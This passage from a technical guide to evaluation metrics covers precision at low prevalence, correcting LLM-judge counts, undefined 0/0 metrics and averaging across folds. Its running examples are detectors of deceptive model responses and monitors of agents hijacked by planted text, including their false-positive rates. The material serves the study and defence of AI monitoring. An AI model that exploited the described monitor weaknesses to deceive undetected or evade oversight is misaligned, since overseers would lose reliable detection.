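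| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.074 | 0.900 | 0.850 |

Accuracy rises as the other scores fall, because the classifier recognizes negatives better than positives and negatives make up more of the set. Among the metrics Baygin and colleagues list, recall, specificity, balanced accuracy, Youden's J and AUROC stay the same when only prevalence changes. Precision, F1, MCC, accuracy, Cohen's kappa, average precision and the usual calibration scores change.

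Net benefit also changes with prevalence, and it is positive only when precision is higher than the threshold probability t. At 0.5% prevalence, the example classifier's precision is 0.126, so it is barely worth using for the team described earlier, whose t is 0.1. Below about 0.4% prevalence, the team would do better to flag nothing.

A score that changes with prevalence can still be useful for comparing classifiers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check papers for made-up references, projects precision to a prevalence of 2%. GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.3%, because Gemini raises far fewer false alarms, although it finds fewer of the made-up references. A flag from GPT-5.1 only doubles the odds that a reference is made up. According to the paper, a benchmark's ranking of tools still holds at any prevalence.

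When the share of positives changes, the ordering of classifiers by precision at fixed thresholds stays the same, because it depends only on recall divided by the false-positive rate. The ordering by F1 can change. In Collot and colleagues' example, judge B had a slightly higher F1 than judge A when 8.3% of the responses were violations, but at 50%, A would have an F1 of 0.80 and B would have 0.69.

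Projecting precision to a lower prevalence can also reverse the conclusion a test set suggests. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared detectors of AI-generated images with an ensemble of several of them. The paper's main results favored the ensemble, but at 1% prevalence the ensemble's precision would be only 0.128, compared with 0.565 for one of the single detectors, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times as high.

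*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) provides real data for checking the formula. It reports on a competition in which 11 teams built detectors for early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus. About 12% of the 26,408 test images were positive. The organizers also evaluated the detectors on repeated samples with one positive per 100 negatives, closer to the proportion that doctors see. The winning detector had an AUROC of 0.920. At a recall of 90%, its precision was 0.320 on the full set and 0.035 at the lower prevalence. The formula predicts 0.033 at the lower prevalence, given the precision of 0.320 on the full set. The team with the highest average precision also differed between the two prevalences.

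### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven earlier evaluations of detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls and flag sessions in which planted text has redirected the agent. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of each test set that contained both classes, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

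They then tested their own detectors on 831 hijacked sessions and 825 others from AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. They set each detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. One detector, a logistic regression on which tools the agent called and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. These rates imply a precision of about 0.80 on the test set, but 0.076 at a 2% attack rate. At that attack rate, an analyst would receive 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be real.

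A recurrent network that read the order of the tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936, only 0.057 higher, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.238, three times as high, because its false-positive rate was 0.045. The higher precision came with a lower recall, 0.682.

Abbasi and colleagues also adapt average precision to rare attacks by computing each precision in its formula at a chosen prevalence. This works better than subtracting or dividing by prevalence because it uses the false-positive rate at every threshold. The logistic regression's average precision at 2% prevalence was 0.232, compared with about 0.022 for a random ranking. Reweighting uses every positive at every prevalence. An earlier version of the study instead discarded attacks until they made up 2% of the test set, which gave a confidence interval 2.46 times as wide.

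For the example classifier, average precision falls from 0.680 at 8% prevalence to 0.425 at 0.5%. Most of the 0.425 comes from the three deceptive responses that rank above every honest one, because the calculation leaves their precision at 1. Abbasi and colleagues had the same problem with a detector that raised no false alarms on 825 sessions. They reported its precision at 2% prevalence as 1.000 but added that it could be as low as 0.771 if the false-positive rate were 0.4%, the highest plausible value.

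### Which negatives

Reweighting changes only the proportions of the two classes, so it assumes that the positives and negatives in the test set resemble those in use. In the AgentDrift test, 27% of the negatives were "hard", meaning harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. The logistic regression flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of the ordinary ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was therefore 0.117 with ordinary negatives alone, 0.076 with the test mixture and 0.039 with hard negatives alone.

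If a paper reports the false-positive rate for each kind of negative, rather than a single overall rate, users can calculate the rate for their own mixture of negatives. With 1% hard negatives, the logistic regression would have a false-positive rate of 0.121 and a precision of 0.115.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defenses against deceptive attacks, likewise notes that including deliberately difficult harmless cases can make a defense look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. The paper recommends estimating the false-positive rate on the traffic the defense will handle and reporting precision for a range of plausible attack rates, since the true rate is rarely known. It also suggests improving precision without changing the detector by running checks only at high-value decision points, where attacks are more common.

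Reweighting the test results for rarer positives doesn't help when the negatives in use are unlike any in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from the recurrent network to imitate an agent with tools the network had never seen. The network's false-positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737. Even if it caught every attack, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be 0.027.

The same monitor can have very different false positive rates on different benchmarks. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.320 on sessions like AgentDojo's and 0.054 on sessions like AgentDrift's.

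When positives are very rare, the share of real traffic that a classifier flags is close to its false-positive rate, because nearly all the responses are negative. This makes the false-positive rate easy to check. The example classifier would flag 2.5% of all responses at 0.5% prevalence, and 2.2% of honest ones. If it flagged 10% of real traffic, its builders would know that something had changed without reading any responses. Recall has no comparable check, because the missed positives are mixed in with the negatives that the classifier doesn't flag.

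### Correcting a judge's count

The share of responses that a classifier flags also contains information about prevalence. Many researchers use an LLM judge for exactly this purpose. As in the argument for balanced accuracy, the judge's raw rate is on average recall × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x), where x is the true rate. Solving for x gives

x = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

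Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of a disease from a screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0.603 for the example classifier. If the classifier flags 4% of a new model's responses, the corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.0217)/0.603, or about 3.0%. The precision on the new model is then 0.030 × 0.625/0.04, or 0.47.

A raw rate of 2% gives an estimate of −0.3%, because it is below the 2.2% that false alarms would produce on average if the model never deceived. This can happen by chance or because the judge has a lower false-positive rate on the new responses. The code that Lee and colleagues provide replaces negative estimates with 0, which is sensible for a single model. Averaging many such estimates would overstate the rate, because the code raises the negative estimates and leaves the others unchanged.

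The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, since recall and specificity are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − x)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + x² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / J².

Here p is the raw rate on n new responses, r is recall, s is specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled positives and negatives used to measure them. Lee and colleagues recommend an interval that adjusts this formula for small samples. If the example classifier flags 40 of 1,000 new responses, their 95% interval runs from 0 to 8.4%.

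About three quarters of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty in specificity. When deception is rare, most flags may be false alarms, so the estimate depends heavily on how well the false-positive rate is known. The best split of 100 labels for this purpose would be about ten honest responses for each deceptive one, close to the 92 and 8 in the example set. Measuring recall would require mostly deceptive responses instead.

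Reviewers could also skip the judge and label 100 randomly chosen responses from the new model. At a true rate of 3%, the standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge is the better choice, assuming it can label an unlimited number of responses. At a true rate of 3%, a judge with equal recall and specificity would need both to be above about 0.97. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they examined was the better choice for the comparison they tested. GPT-4.1-mini was the better choice on AlpacaEval, an easier set. Using the judge is more worthwhile when one set of human labels can be reused for many models.

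Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with a recall of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 test cases and 200 labelled cases. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested.

They then estimated how often each of six models won on Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes as labels. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

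The noise added by the correction can outweigh the bias it removes. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction helped Gemini-3-Flash, whose raw rates never ranked the six models correctly and whose corrected rates did so in 37 splits. It hurt GPT-4.1, a better judge, whose raw rates gave the right order in 86 splits and whose corrected rates did so in only 46. When the researchers used 40% of the votes as labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, giving the right order in 75 splits, compared with 61 for the raw rates.

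### When the correction breaks down

If recall and specificity add up to 1, the corrected rate is undefined because the formula's denominator, J (recall + specificity − 1), is zero. Such a judge flags the same share of deceptive and honest responses, so its raw rate is the same whatever the true rate is. When J is slightly above zero, the corrected rate is defined but very sensitive to errors in the raw rate. An error of one percentage point in the raw rate changes the corrected rate by 1.7 points when J is 0.603, and by 10 points when J is 0.1.

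Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's recall and specificity on one model's answers and reuse those estimates for another's. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction stays unbiased when the true rate differs between the labelled set and the new responses, provided the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The correction therefore suits enriched sets, and researchers may be tempted to save labels by sharing them between models. Fiedler is concerned that a judge may detect one model's mistakes more reliably than another's.

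In the test, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro, whose correct answers are known. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. On the biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The judge's J was 0.094 on Gemma's answers and 0.382 on Qwen's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead.

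| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rates | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Correction with labels from Qwen's answers only | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Correction with separate labels for each model | −0.002 | −0.635 to 0.528 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | 0.149 | 0.059 to 0.237 |

The wrong model came out ahead on the raw rates. Sharing labels made the error much larger and produced an interval that excluded the true value. With separate labels, the interval no longer wrongly excluded the true value, but it was too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from the human-labelled average and adjusts it using the judge, correctly ranked the better model first but overestimated its lead.

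Checking J in advance would have caught the problem in biology but would have helped less with the mathematics questions, where J was 0.397 for Gemma and 0.516 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. Gemma's true lead in accuracy was 0.3 points, yet the correction with shared labels estimated it at −8.9 points, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Fiedler therefore considers a small difference in J necessary but not sufficient for sharing labels, and recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for each model, with intervals.

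The danger is greater for rare behavior, because a small change in the false-positive rate can be as large as the rate being measured. Suppose two models each deceive in 3% of responses, but the example classifier's false-positive rate is 2.2% on the first model and 4.2% on the second. Correcting both models' results with the first model's error rates gives estimates of 3.0% and 6.2%, so the second model appears to deceive about twice as often. A test on 92 honest responses from each model would give about two false positives for the first and four for the second, and that difference would be the only sign of the problem.

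PPI++ avoids sharing labels and degrades more gently as J falls, because it shifts weight from the judge to the human labels. But it needs a random sample of the model's own responses, and an enriched set biases it. In the example set, reviewers found 8 deceptive responses and the classifier flagged 7. The simplest version of the method adds this difference, one percentage point, to the new model's raw rate of 4%, giving 5%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 3%. A random sample would remove this bias, but at a true rate of 3%, 100 labels would include only about three deceptive responses.

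## When a metric has no value

If a model deceives in 3% of its responses, about one in 21 random samples of 100 responses contains no deceptive ones. If it deceives in 0.5%, 61% of such samples contain none. Recall on those samples is 0/0, which is undefined. Precision is also undefined whenever a classifier flags nothing. Evaluation software often prints a number anyway, and that number depends on the library, its version and its settings.

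### Which formulas fail

Baygin and colleagues list the conditions under which each formula becomes 0/0.

| Metric | Undefined when | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP + FP = 0 | The classifier flagged nothing |
| Recall | TP + FN = 0 | The test set has no positives |
| False-positive rate | FP + TN = 0 | The test set has no negatives |
| F1 | TP + FP + FN = 0 | There are no positives and the classifier flagged nothing |
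| Balanced accuracy | TP + FN = 0 or FP + TN = 0 | One class is absent, so one of the two rates is missing |
| MCC | Any row or column total is 0 | One class is absent, or the classifier gave every case the same label |
| AUROC | One class is absent | There are no positive-negative pairs to compare |
| Average precision | TP + FN = 0 | There are no positives, so recall has no steps |

Accuracy is not in the table because it is undefined only for an empty test set. Average precision is still defined when the test set has no negatives, but it then equals 1 for every ranking because every flagged example is positive.

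The entry for F1 applies to the formula used so far, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). Many textbooks instead define F1 as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The two formulas agree whenever the classifier catches at least one positive, but the second is undefined when the classifier catches none. For example, if a classifier flags 7 of the 100 example responses and all 7 are honest, precision and recall are both 0, so 2PR/(P + R) is 0/0, while the formula with counts gives 0/15, or 0. If the classifier flags nothing, precision is undefined and so is 2PR/(P + R), but the formula with counts gives 0/8, also 0.

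Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted how many confusion matrices leave each metric undefined. There are 176,851 ways to distribute 100 cases over the four cells. By their formulas, F1 computed from counts is undefined for one of these matrices, precision and recall for 101 each, MCC for 400, and F1 computed from precision and recall for 5,151. MCC is undefined when any row or column total is zero. Each of the four totals is zero in 101 matrices, and subtracting 4 for the matrices counted twice, which have every case in one cell, gives 400.

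These counts include every possible mix of positives and negatives. With 8 deceptive and 92 honest responses fixed, as in the example, only 837 matrices remain. Precision is undefined in one of them, MCC in two, and F1 computed from precision and recall in 93. F1 computed directly from the counts is defined in all 837, so code that uses this formula avoids those 93 undefined values.

### How tests of language models produce them

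The simplest cause of an undefined metric is a model that behaves well, as Claude Opus 5 did in the AgentDecept benchmark. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, had the same problem with three open-weight models. They asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true, and treated a low stated belief as a sign of deception. On ThoughtCrime, one of their benchmarks, with 100 scenarios, the share of responses judged deceptive was between 0.00 and 0.01 unless the prompt asked for a false answer. They omit the AUROC for those cases because they compute it only where each class has at least ten responses.

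Their minimum also applies when the AUROC is defined but means very little. A rate of 0.01 on 100 scenarios is about one deceptive response. The AUROC is then the share of the other 99 responses that score below that one, so it describes only the rank of a single response. The example set, with 8 positives, would also fall below the minimum of ten.

A metric can also be undefined because the classifier always gives the same answer. The smallest language model that Ma and colleagues trained on helpline calls answered "no" to every call on the high-risk question. Its precision was 0/0 and its MCC was also undefined, but its recall was 0 out of 18. A strict threshold on a probe has the same effect if every score falls below it.

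Breaking results down by category can produce undefined values even when the test set is large. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested language models on finding faults in written requirements and reported precision for each quality criterion. It omits the category "Unsure of Category" because precision there is 0/0, or "mathematically undefined". Two other categories, "No Issues" and "Necessary", had a precision of 0.00 because every flag in them was wrong. If the paper had reported the undefined value as 0, readers would have seen three categories at 0.00 and assumed that the models made the same mistake in all of them. Reporting it as 1 would have made the category look the same as "Correct", where precision was 1.00 because every flag was right.

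*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks in agents that keep a memory, shows how reporting counts can distinguish a perfect score from an undefined one. It tested an LLM judge on 855 labelled pairs and gives all four cells of the confusion matrix for each type of violation. The rarest type, "Appropriateness", has 16 positives, of which the judge caught 12, with 3 false alarms. Another table breaks the results down by dataset, but gives only the false positives and false negatives from the matrix. For one of three tests on 186 pairs from the Enron dataset, it lists precision, recall and F1 of 1.00, with no errors of either kind. The judge probably did catch real violations there, but software that replaces 0/0 with 1 would give the same figures for a set with no violations and no flags. The number of true positives would show which case applies.

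A subgroup can have no positives by chance. Suppose the 100 example responses come from four tasks, 25 from each, and the 8 deceptive responses fall at random among them. There is a 35% chance that at least one task has no deceptive responses, which leaves recall and AUROC undefined for that task. If a task has 2 deceptive and 23 honest responses, the classifier (recall 0.625, false-positive rate 0.022) has about an 8% chance of flagging nothing, which leaves precision undefined.

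Papers also print "n/a" for values that do exist. Bajwa and Poesio do this for recall at a 1% false-positive rate on small sets, where their captions explain that the rate is "unreachable". Without a caption, a blank or "n/a" could mean that the rate is unreachable, that the value is 0/0, or that nobody ran the test.

### What the software prints

Scikit-learn's zero_division option lets users choose what replaces an undefined precision, recall or F1. Baygin and colleagues ran version 1.9.1 on one set of predictions in which nothing was flagged and got four results.

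| Setting of zero_division | Precision printed |
|---|---|
| "warn" (the default) | 0, with a warning |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| NaN | NaN |

The library printed an MCC of 0.000 for a rule that never flags anything, although the formula gives 0/0. Baygin and colleagues describe these numbers as library conventions, neither errors nor true values of the metric. Their own code returns NaN ("not a number") whenever a denominator is zero.

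Macro-F1 also depends on the list of classes. In one test, the library gave 0.667 when it took the classes from the data and 0.444 when the user specified three classes, one of which never appeared in the data. The absent class had an undefined F1, which the library counted as 0 when averaging the three classes' F1 scores.

Scikit-learn added the NaN setting in June 2023, according to the release notes for *Version 1.3* (2023). When users choose it, the library leaves undefined values out of averages. The same release fixed the library's summary report, which could give NaN for one kind of average and 0.0 for another when the input was empty. In October 2023, the developers fixed a bug in the new setting that occurred when several processes ran in parallel, as in cross-validation. Each process had its own copy of NaN, which the code did not recognize as the same setting.

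According to the notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024), its AUROC function, roc_auc_score, has returned NaN with a warning since December 2024 if only one class is present. Earlier versions stopped with an error. The current page for scikit-fingerprints' *auroc_score*, a function built on scikit-learn's, still describes the error as scikit-learn's behavior, and the reference page for scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score* does not mention the case. An old evaluation script that used to crash on a one-class test set may therefore now finish and print a table with a missing value.

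Scikit-fingerprints, unlike scikit-learn, lets users choose whether the function returns NaN, raises an error or returns a fixed number, such as 0.5 or 1.0, when a set contains only one class. Its developers added the option because such sets "can easily happen" in cross-validation when positives are rare.

Alibaba's *Source code for recis.metrics.auroc* adds a very small number, called an epsilon (ε), to avoid division by zero. This technique can turn an undefined AUROC into the worst or best possible score without warning, depending on where the epsilon goes. With no positives, recall at each threshold is 0/(0 + ε), or 0, if the epsilon is only in the denominator, so the area under the curve is 0. If the epsilon is in the numerator too, recall is ε/ε, or 1, and the area is 1.

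Average precision tends to come out as 0 on a set with no positives. Every positive prediction is wrong, so precision is 0 at every threshold. Recall is undefined, but if the software replaces it with any finite number, the sum of precision times change in recall is 0. One script can therefore print NaN for AUROC and 0 for average precision on the same data.

A precision-recall curve can contain an undefined value even when the test set has positives. At a threshold above every score, the classifier flags nothing, so precision is 0/0 at the point where recall is 0. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that some people use 0 there, some use 1 and others leave the point out. Step-wise average precision is unaffected, because it uses the precision at the end of each step in recall. The trapezoid area, which joins the points with straight lines, can change a lot, especially for a classifier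 with few distinct scores. If the example classifier printed only yes or no, its trapezoid area would be 0.685 with a starting precision of 1, as given earlier, and 0.372 with a starting precision of 0. With the point left out, the area would be 0.149, because the curve would cover only the part to the right of the classifier's one real point.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* recommends that everyone use the same library or evaluation server. This would help with the starting point of the curve, but users would also need to use the same settings, because the same precision calculation can give four different results depending on them.

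scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) also lets users choose what Cohen's kappa returns when it is undefined. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and researchers often use it to compare an LLM judge with a human. If both call every response safe, their observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 1, so kappa is (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), or 0/0.

### Choosing what to print

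When a metric is undefined, the effect of substituting a constant depends on whether the test set or the classifier caused the problem. If a test set has no positives, recall and AUROC are undefined for every classifier tested on it. A constant then gives every classifier the same score, which leaves their ranking on that set unchanged but can distort an average with other sets. Precision is undefined when a classifier flags nothing, so a constant there rewards or penalizes the classifier for flagging nothing.

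The case for reporting an undefined metric as 0 is strongest for F1. On a set with no positives, TP is always 0, so any classifier that raises a false alarm has an F1 of 0, however many it raises. Giving 0 to a classifier that raises none continues the pattern, but that classifier has made no mistakes and gets the same score as one that flags everything. A precision of 0 implies that all the flags were wrong, when there were no flags. An AUROC of 0 is false, because it would mean that every positive scored below every negative, and reversing the scores would then make the classifier perfect.

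*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) points out that when lower values of a measure are better, replacing x/0 with 0 encourages a classifier to make predictions that leave the measure undefined. For example, the false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, so a classifier could get a perfect 0 by never flagging anything. The paper instead uses a constant chosen so that leaving the measure undefined is always a disadvantage. This removes the incentive, but it would also penalize a monitor for flagging nothing when the model it monitors has done nothing wrong.

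Replacing an undefined value with zero works best for MCC. A rule that never flags anything is as uninformative as random guessing, which has an MCC of about 0. In the example set, a classifier that flagged one response at random would have an 8% chance of picking a deceptive one, for an MCC of 0.341, and a 92% chance of picking an honest one, for an MCC of −0.030. Its average MCC would be 0. This argument holds only when both classes are present. On a set with no positives, MCC is 0/0 both for a perfect classifier and for one that flags half of the responses, so printing 0 for both hides a large difference.

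Some researchers think a classifier should score 1 when there are no labels to find and it predicts none, because its answer is correct. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025), which proposes a metric for texts that can have several labels or none, gives a match of 1 when the predicted and true sets of labels are both empty, and 0 when only one is. This makes sense for a single text, where having no labels is a possible correct answer. But if 95 of 100 texts have no labels, a system that never predicts a label would average at least 0.95 over the texts. Accuracy has the same problem, which F1 was meant to avoid.

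On a whole test set, the convention creates a sudden drop. The table below compares three detectors on 400 honest runs.

| False alarms | F1 with 0/0 as 0 | F1 with 0/0 as 1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

If undefined F1 is set to 1 on a test set with no positives, a single false alarm in 400 examples lowers it from 1 to 0. Whether undefined F1 is set to 0 or 1, a detector with one false alarm gets the same score as a detector with 40. Setting undefined precision to 1 is even harder to defend when the set does have positives. A classifier that flags nothing, and so misses all 8 deceptive responses, would get a precision of 1, and a developer who picked the threshold with the highest precision could choose one at which the detector never flags anything.

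An AUROC of 0.5 "corresponds to random guessing", according to the documentation for TorchMetrics, a library of metrics for the PyTorch framework (Lightning AI's *AUROC*). If a report gives 0.5 for a one-class set, readers will take it as a finding that the detector failed to rank the cases, when its ranking could not be tested. The value also lowers the average of a good detector and raises the average of one that is worse than chance, so it is not neutral, even though it seems to give the detector neither credit nor blame.

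**NaN** is the only option that is accurate for every metric in the first table, but it causes problems in later calculations. Ordinary arithmetic turns any average that includes NaN into NaN, while functions that skip NaN average over fewer sets than the reader expects. Skipping undefined values or replacing them with zero can also bias the average. Sorting is unreliable because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a script that looks for the model with the highest F1 may pick a different winner if someone changes the order of the models. These problems don't arise in a published table, where "undefined, 0 positives" takes up little space and no later calculation depends on it.

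Leaving a category or model out of the table is reasonable if the paper states which one and why, as *Two Truths and A Lie?* does. Otherwise, readers lose information about the models or the test. A category that no model flagged may be the one the models cannot detect, and a model with no deceptive runs may be the safest one tested. Dropping a class can also change what a metric measures. If software averages recall over only the classes present, balanced accuracy on a set with no positives becomes specificity. A detector with 40 false alarms on 400 honest runs would then have a "balanced accuracy" of 0.90, even though the set contained no deceptive runs to detect.

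**Omitting the metric.** A researcher can decide in advance not to report a metric below a minimum number of cases. Asad and colleagues require ten per class, and Gao requires 40 positives. Unlike the replacement values, a minimum also excludes values that are defined but rest on one or two responses. Choosing the minimum is a matter of judgment. With ten positives, changing the rank of one of them can still move the AUROC by up to 0.1. *The Dutch Draw* (2022) derives baseline scores for many metrics but derives no statistics for the prevalence threshold. That metric becomes 0/0 for so many predictions that the best baseline would depend on the arbitrary constant put in its place.

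Briscoe and colleagues propose cross-prior smoothing, a method for small subgroups that adjusts a group's four counts using those of other groups. They report that it makes estimates more stable and reduces their error. Adding even a fraction of another group's counts removes the zero denominators. If a group has no positives of its own, however, its smoothed recall is simply that of the other groups. This may be a sensible guess about how a detector will perform on a new task, but a paper that reports it should call it an estimate from other tasks, because this task had no positives on which to test the detector.

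In a published table, it is usually best to print "undefined" with the counts that caused it, such as "0 of 0 flagged". An automated search for the best threshold or model may need a number instead, and that number should penalize a classifier that flags nothing when the set has positives. MCC can still be reported as 0 when both classes are present, provided the paper states that the classifier gave every case the same label.

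### A test set with no positives

A test set with no positives can still be used to measure false alarms, because the false-positive rate needs only negatives. It is better to give the rate with its count, such as "1 false alarm in 400 honest runs", than as a percentage alone. For the detectors in the last table, the 95% Wilson intervals run from 0 to 0.95% with no false alarms, from 0.04% to 1.4% with one, and from 7.4% to 13.3% with 40. The third detector is clearly worse than the other two, but 400 runs are too few to tell the other two apart.

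The false-positive rate also helps a team estimate how many alerts it will have to review. With one false alarm in 400 runs, a team monitoring 100,000 honest runs should expect about 250 alerts, though the interval extends from about 40 to 1,400. When a model rarely misbehaves, almost every alert will be false, so this estimate is often what the team most needs. Accuracy is also defined on a test set of only honest runs, but it equals one minus the false-positive rate, so it adds no information. Reporting an accuracy of 99.75% could also mislead readers into thinking the detector had caught something.

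Finding no positives is a result about the model being tested. If reviewers find no deception in 400 randomly chosen runs, the 95% interval for the model's deception rate is 0 to 0.95%, assuming their labels are right. This interval applies only to the tasks in the test, and a benchmark that gives a model no incentive to deceive will also produce zero positives.

If the tested model never misbehaves, recall has to be measured elsewhere, usually on a model that does. Zhang and colleagues tested their probe on Gemini runs for this reason. A paper can report that recall beside the false-positive rate on the well-behaved model, as long as it names the source of each. Suppose a detector caught 62.5% of another model's deceptive runs and raised one false alarm in 400 honest runs of the well-behaved model. At a deception rate of 0.5%, the formula for precision at a given prevalence gives 0.56. With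 the false-positive rate at the top of its interval, precision falls to 0.18. Both figures assume that the detector would catch this model's lies as often as the other's.

Pooling the two models' runs to compute one AUROC is riskier. All the positives would come from one model and most or all of the negatives from the other, so a detector could score well by recognizing each model's writing style. If the misbehaving model also produced honest runs, an AUROC computed on its runs alone avoids the problem.

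## Averaging over folds, datasets and classes

Most papers have several confusion matrices to summarize, one for each dataset, behavior or class. Researchers can pool the counts and compute one score, or compute a score for each part and average the scores. The two methods give the same accuracy if the parts are equally large. They usually give different F1 and AUROC values, and when positives are rare, this difference can be larger than the difference between two competing classifiers.

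The same question arises with small datasets because researchers often use cross-validation to test classifiers on them. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the labelled cases into k equal parts, called folds. They train a classifier on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. Stratified cross-validation also spreads each class as evenly as possible over the folds.

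The example set has eight deceptive responses, so with ten stratified folds, eight folds would have one each and two would have none. With random folds, each fold has a 42% chance of having none, so about four of the ten would be expected to have none. Recall and AUROC are 0/0 on any fold without a deceptive response.

### Three F1 scores from the same predictions

Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that researchers computed F1 under cross-validation in different ways, mostly without saying how. Some computed F1 in each fold and averaged the results. Others averaged precision and recall over the folds and took the harmonic mean of the two averages. A third method is to add up the true positives, false positives and false negatives over all folds and compute F1 once.

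To show how much this matters, Forman and Scholz trained a text classifier on 1,504 documents, 15 of them positive, with four stratified folds.

| Fold | Positives | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
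| Mean of the folds | | | | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Pooled counts | 15 | 14 | 19 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The mean of the four folds' F1 scores is 0.69, while F1 computed from the pooled counts is 0.58. The harmonic mean of the average precision (0.60) and average recall (0.94) is 0.73. Most of the difference between the averaged and pooled results comes from fold 3, which has 17 of the 33 flags but only a quarter of the weight in an average. Of all the flagged documents, 42% were positive, which is lower than the average precision of 60%.

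In a second task, each of the four folds had 4 positives, and the classifier raised no false alarms. It caught 2, 0, 4 and 4 of the positives. It flagged nothing in the second fold, so its precision there was undefined. Some software sets the precision of such a fold to 0, and some leaves the fold out of the average.

| | Undefined fold counted as 0 | Undefined fold skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the folds' F1 scores | 0.67 | 0.89 |
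| F1 from mean precision and mean recall | 0.68 | 0.91 |

The pooled counts (10 positives caught, 6 missed) give 0.77, and no fold needs special treatment. Skipping raises the score so much because it removes the fold in which the classifier missed every positive.

The example set can give a more extreme result. Suppose its counts came from ten stratified folds, and the two false alarms fell in the two folds without deceptive responses. Five folds then have an F1 of 1. Three others have one missed deceptive response and no flags, so their precision is undefined. The last two have no deceptive responses, so their recall is undefined. Skipping the five folds with undefined values gives an average F1 of 1.000, even though the classifier missed 3 of 8 deceptive responses. Counting those folds as 0 gives 0.500, and pooling the counts gives the same 0.667 as before.

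### Why the average is biased

Counting undefined folds as 0 makes the average F1 too low, even though the count formula for F1 also gives 0 for a fold with missed positives. The average is too low because F1 is concave in the number of true positives, so each additional true positive adds less than the one before. In a fold with 4 positives and no false positives, F1 is 0, 0.40, 0.67, 0.86 or 1 for 0 to 4 true positives, so the first adds 0.40 and the fourth adds 0.14.

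Suppose two folds each have 4 positive examples and the classifier makes no false positives. If it finds 2 positives in each fold, the average F1 is 0.67. If it finds none in one fold and all 4 in the other, the total is the same but the average is 0.50. Chance makes some folds worse and others better, and the worse folds lower the average by more than the better ones raise it. The pooled F1 is 0.67 in both cases because it depends only on the totals.

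Forman and Scholz measured the bias by simulating ten-fold cross-validation a million times for each setting. Each run had 1,000 cases, 1% to 25% of them positive. They fixed the classifier's true precision and recall in advance, so they knew the correct F1. Averages that counted undefined folds as 0 were too low, and averages that skipped them were too high. The pooled F1 was slightly too low, but its bias was about a hundredth the size of theirs.

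At 1% prevalence, stratification puts one positive in each fold, and a classifier with a true precision and recall of 0.80 flags nothing in about one fold in six. Counting those folds as 0 gives an average F1 of about 0.75, and skipping them gives about 0.90. With more positives, undefined folds become rare and the two averages converge, but computing F1 from average precision and average recall still overstated it by more than 1% at 5% prevalence. At 5% prevalence and above, the pooled F1 also varied least from run to run.

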